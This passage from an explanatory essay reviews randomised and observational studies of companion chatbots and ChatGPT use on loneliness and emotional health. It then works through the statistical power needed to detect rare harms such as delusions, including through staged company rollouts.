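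Randomised trials rule out reverse causation, because chance decides who uses a chatbot. Yuan and colleagues say that assigning people to use companion chatbots would be neither practical nor ethical, but other researchers have done it with volunteers. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health, though it increased people's desire to connect with others in the first two weeks. The trial had 183 participants, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). With about 90 people in each group, it could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

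*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a larger trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days, some by text and some by voice. The best-known result, reported in MIT Media Lab's *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*, is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. This result is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the version but participants decided how much to use it. Lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

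*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), the main recent trial, tested whether a chatbot's manner affects users by adjusting a model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with them. After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on social health or on emotional health, for which the estimate was zero, with a plausible range of 0.05 standard deviations either way. They slightly improved people's mood at the time, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit faded with repeated sessions.

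This is good evidence that a warmer chatbot has little effect on the average person over a month. But the study did not compare using a chatbot with using none, and a small average change can hide harm to a minority. If 5% of participants got worse by half a standard deviation and everyone else improved by 0.03 standard deviations, the average change would be almost zero. A month is also a short time to detect harms that seem to develop slowly.

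Ordinary trials are far too small to detect rare harms. Suppose delusions severe enough to need hospital treatment affect one person in 10,000 a year, and chatbots double that risk. A trial would have to follow about 235,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Only chatbot companies have that many participants, and they already experiment on their users. Chai, another companion app, for example, tried limiting how much of their chat history people could see. If a company believed an update was safe, it could release it to randomly chosen users a few weeks before everyone else. With 10 million people in each group and OpenAI's published rate of 0.07%, the software would flag about 7,000 people per group each week for possible psychosis or mania. The two counts would typically differ by about 118 people, or 1.7%, by chance alone, so a 5% rise would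 be detectable within a week.

Flags could also rise because the new version encouraged people to confide more. Hospital records would help show whether that explained the rise, but the company would need users' permission to link the records to their accounts. If only one user in 40 agreed, each group would still have 250,000 people, slightly more than the trial in the earlier example would need.
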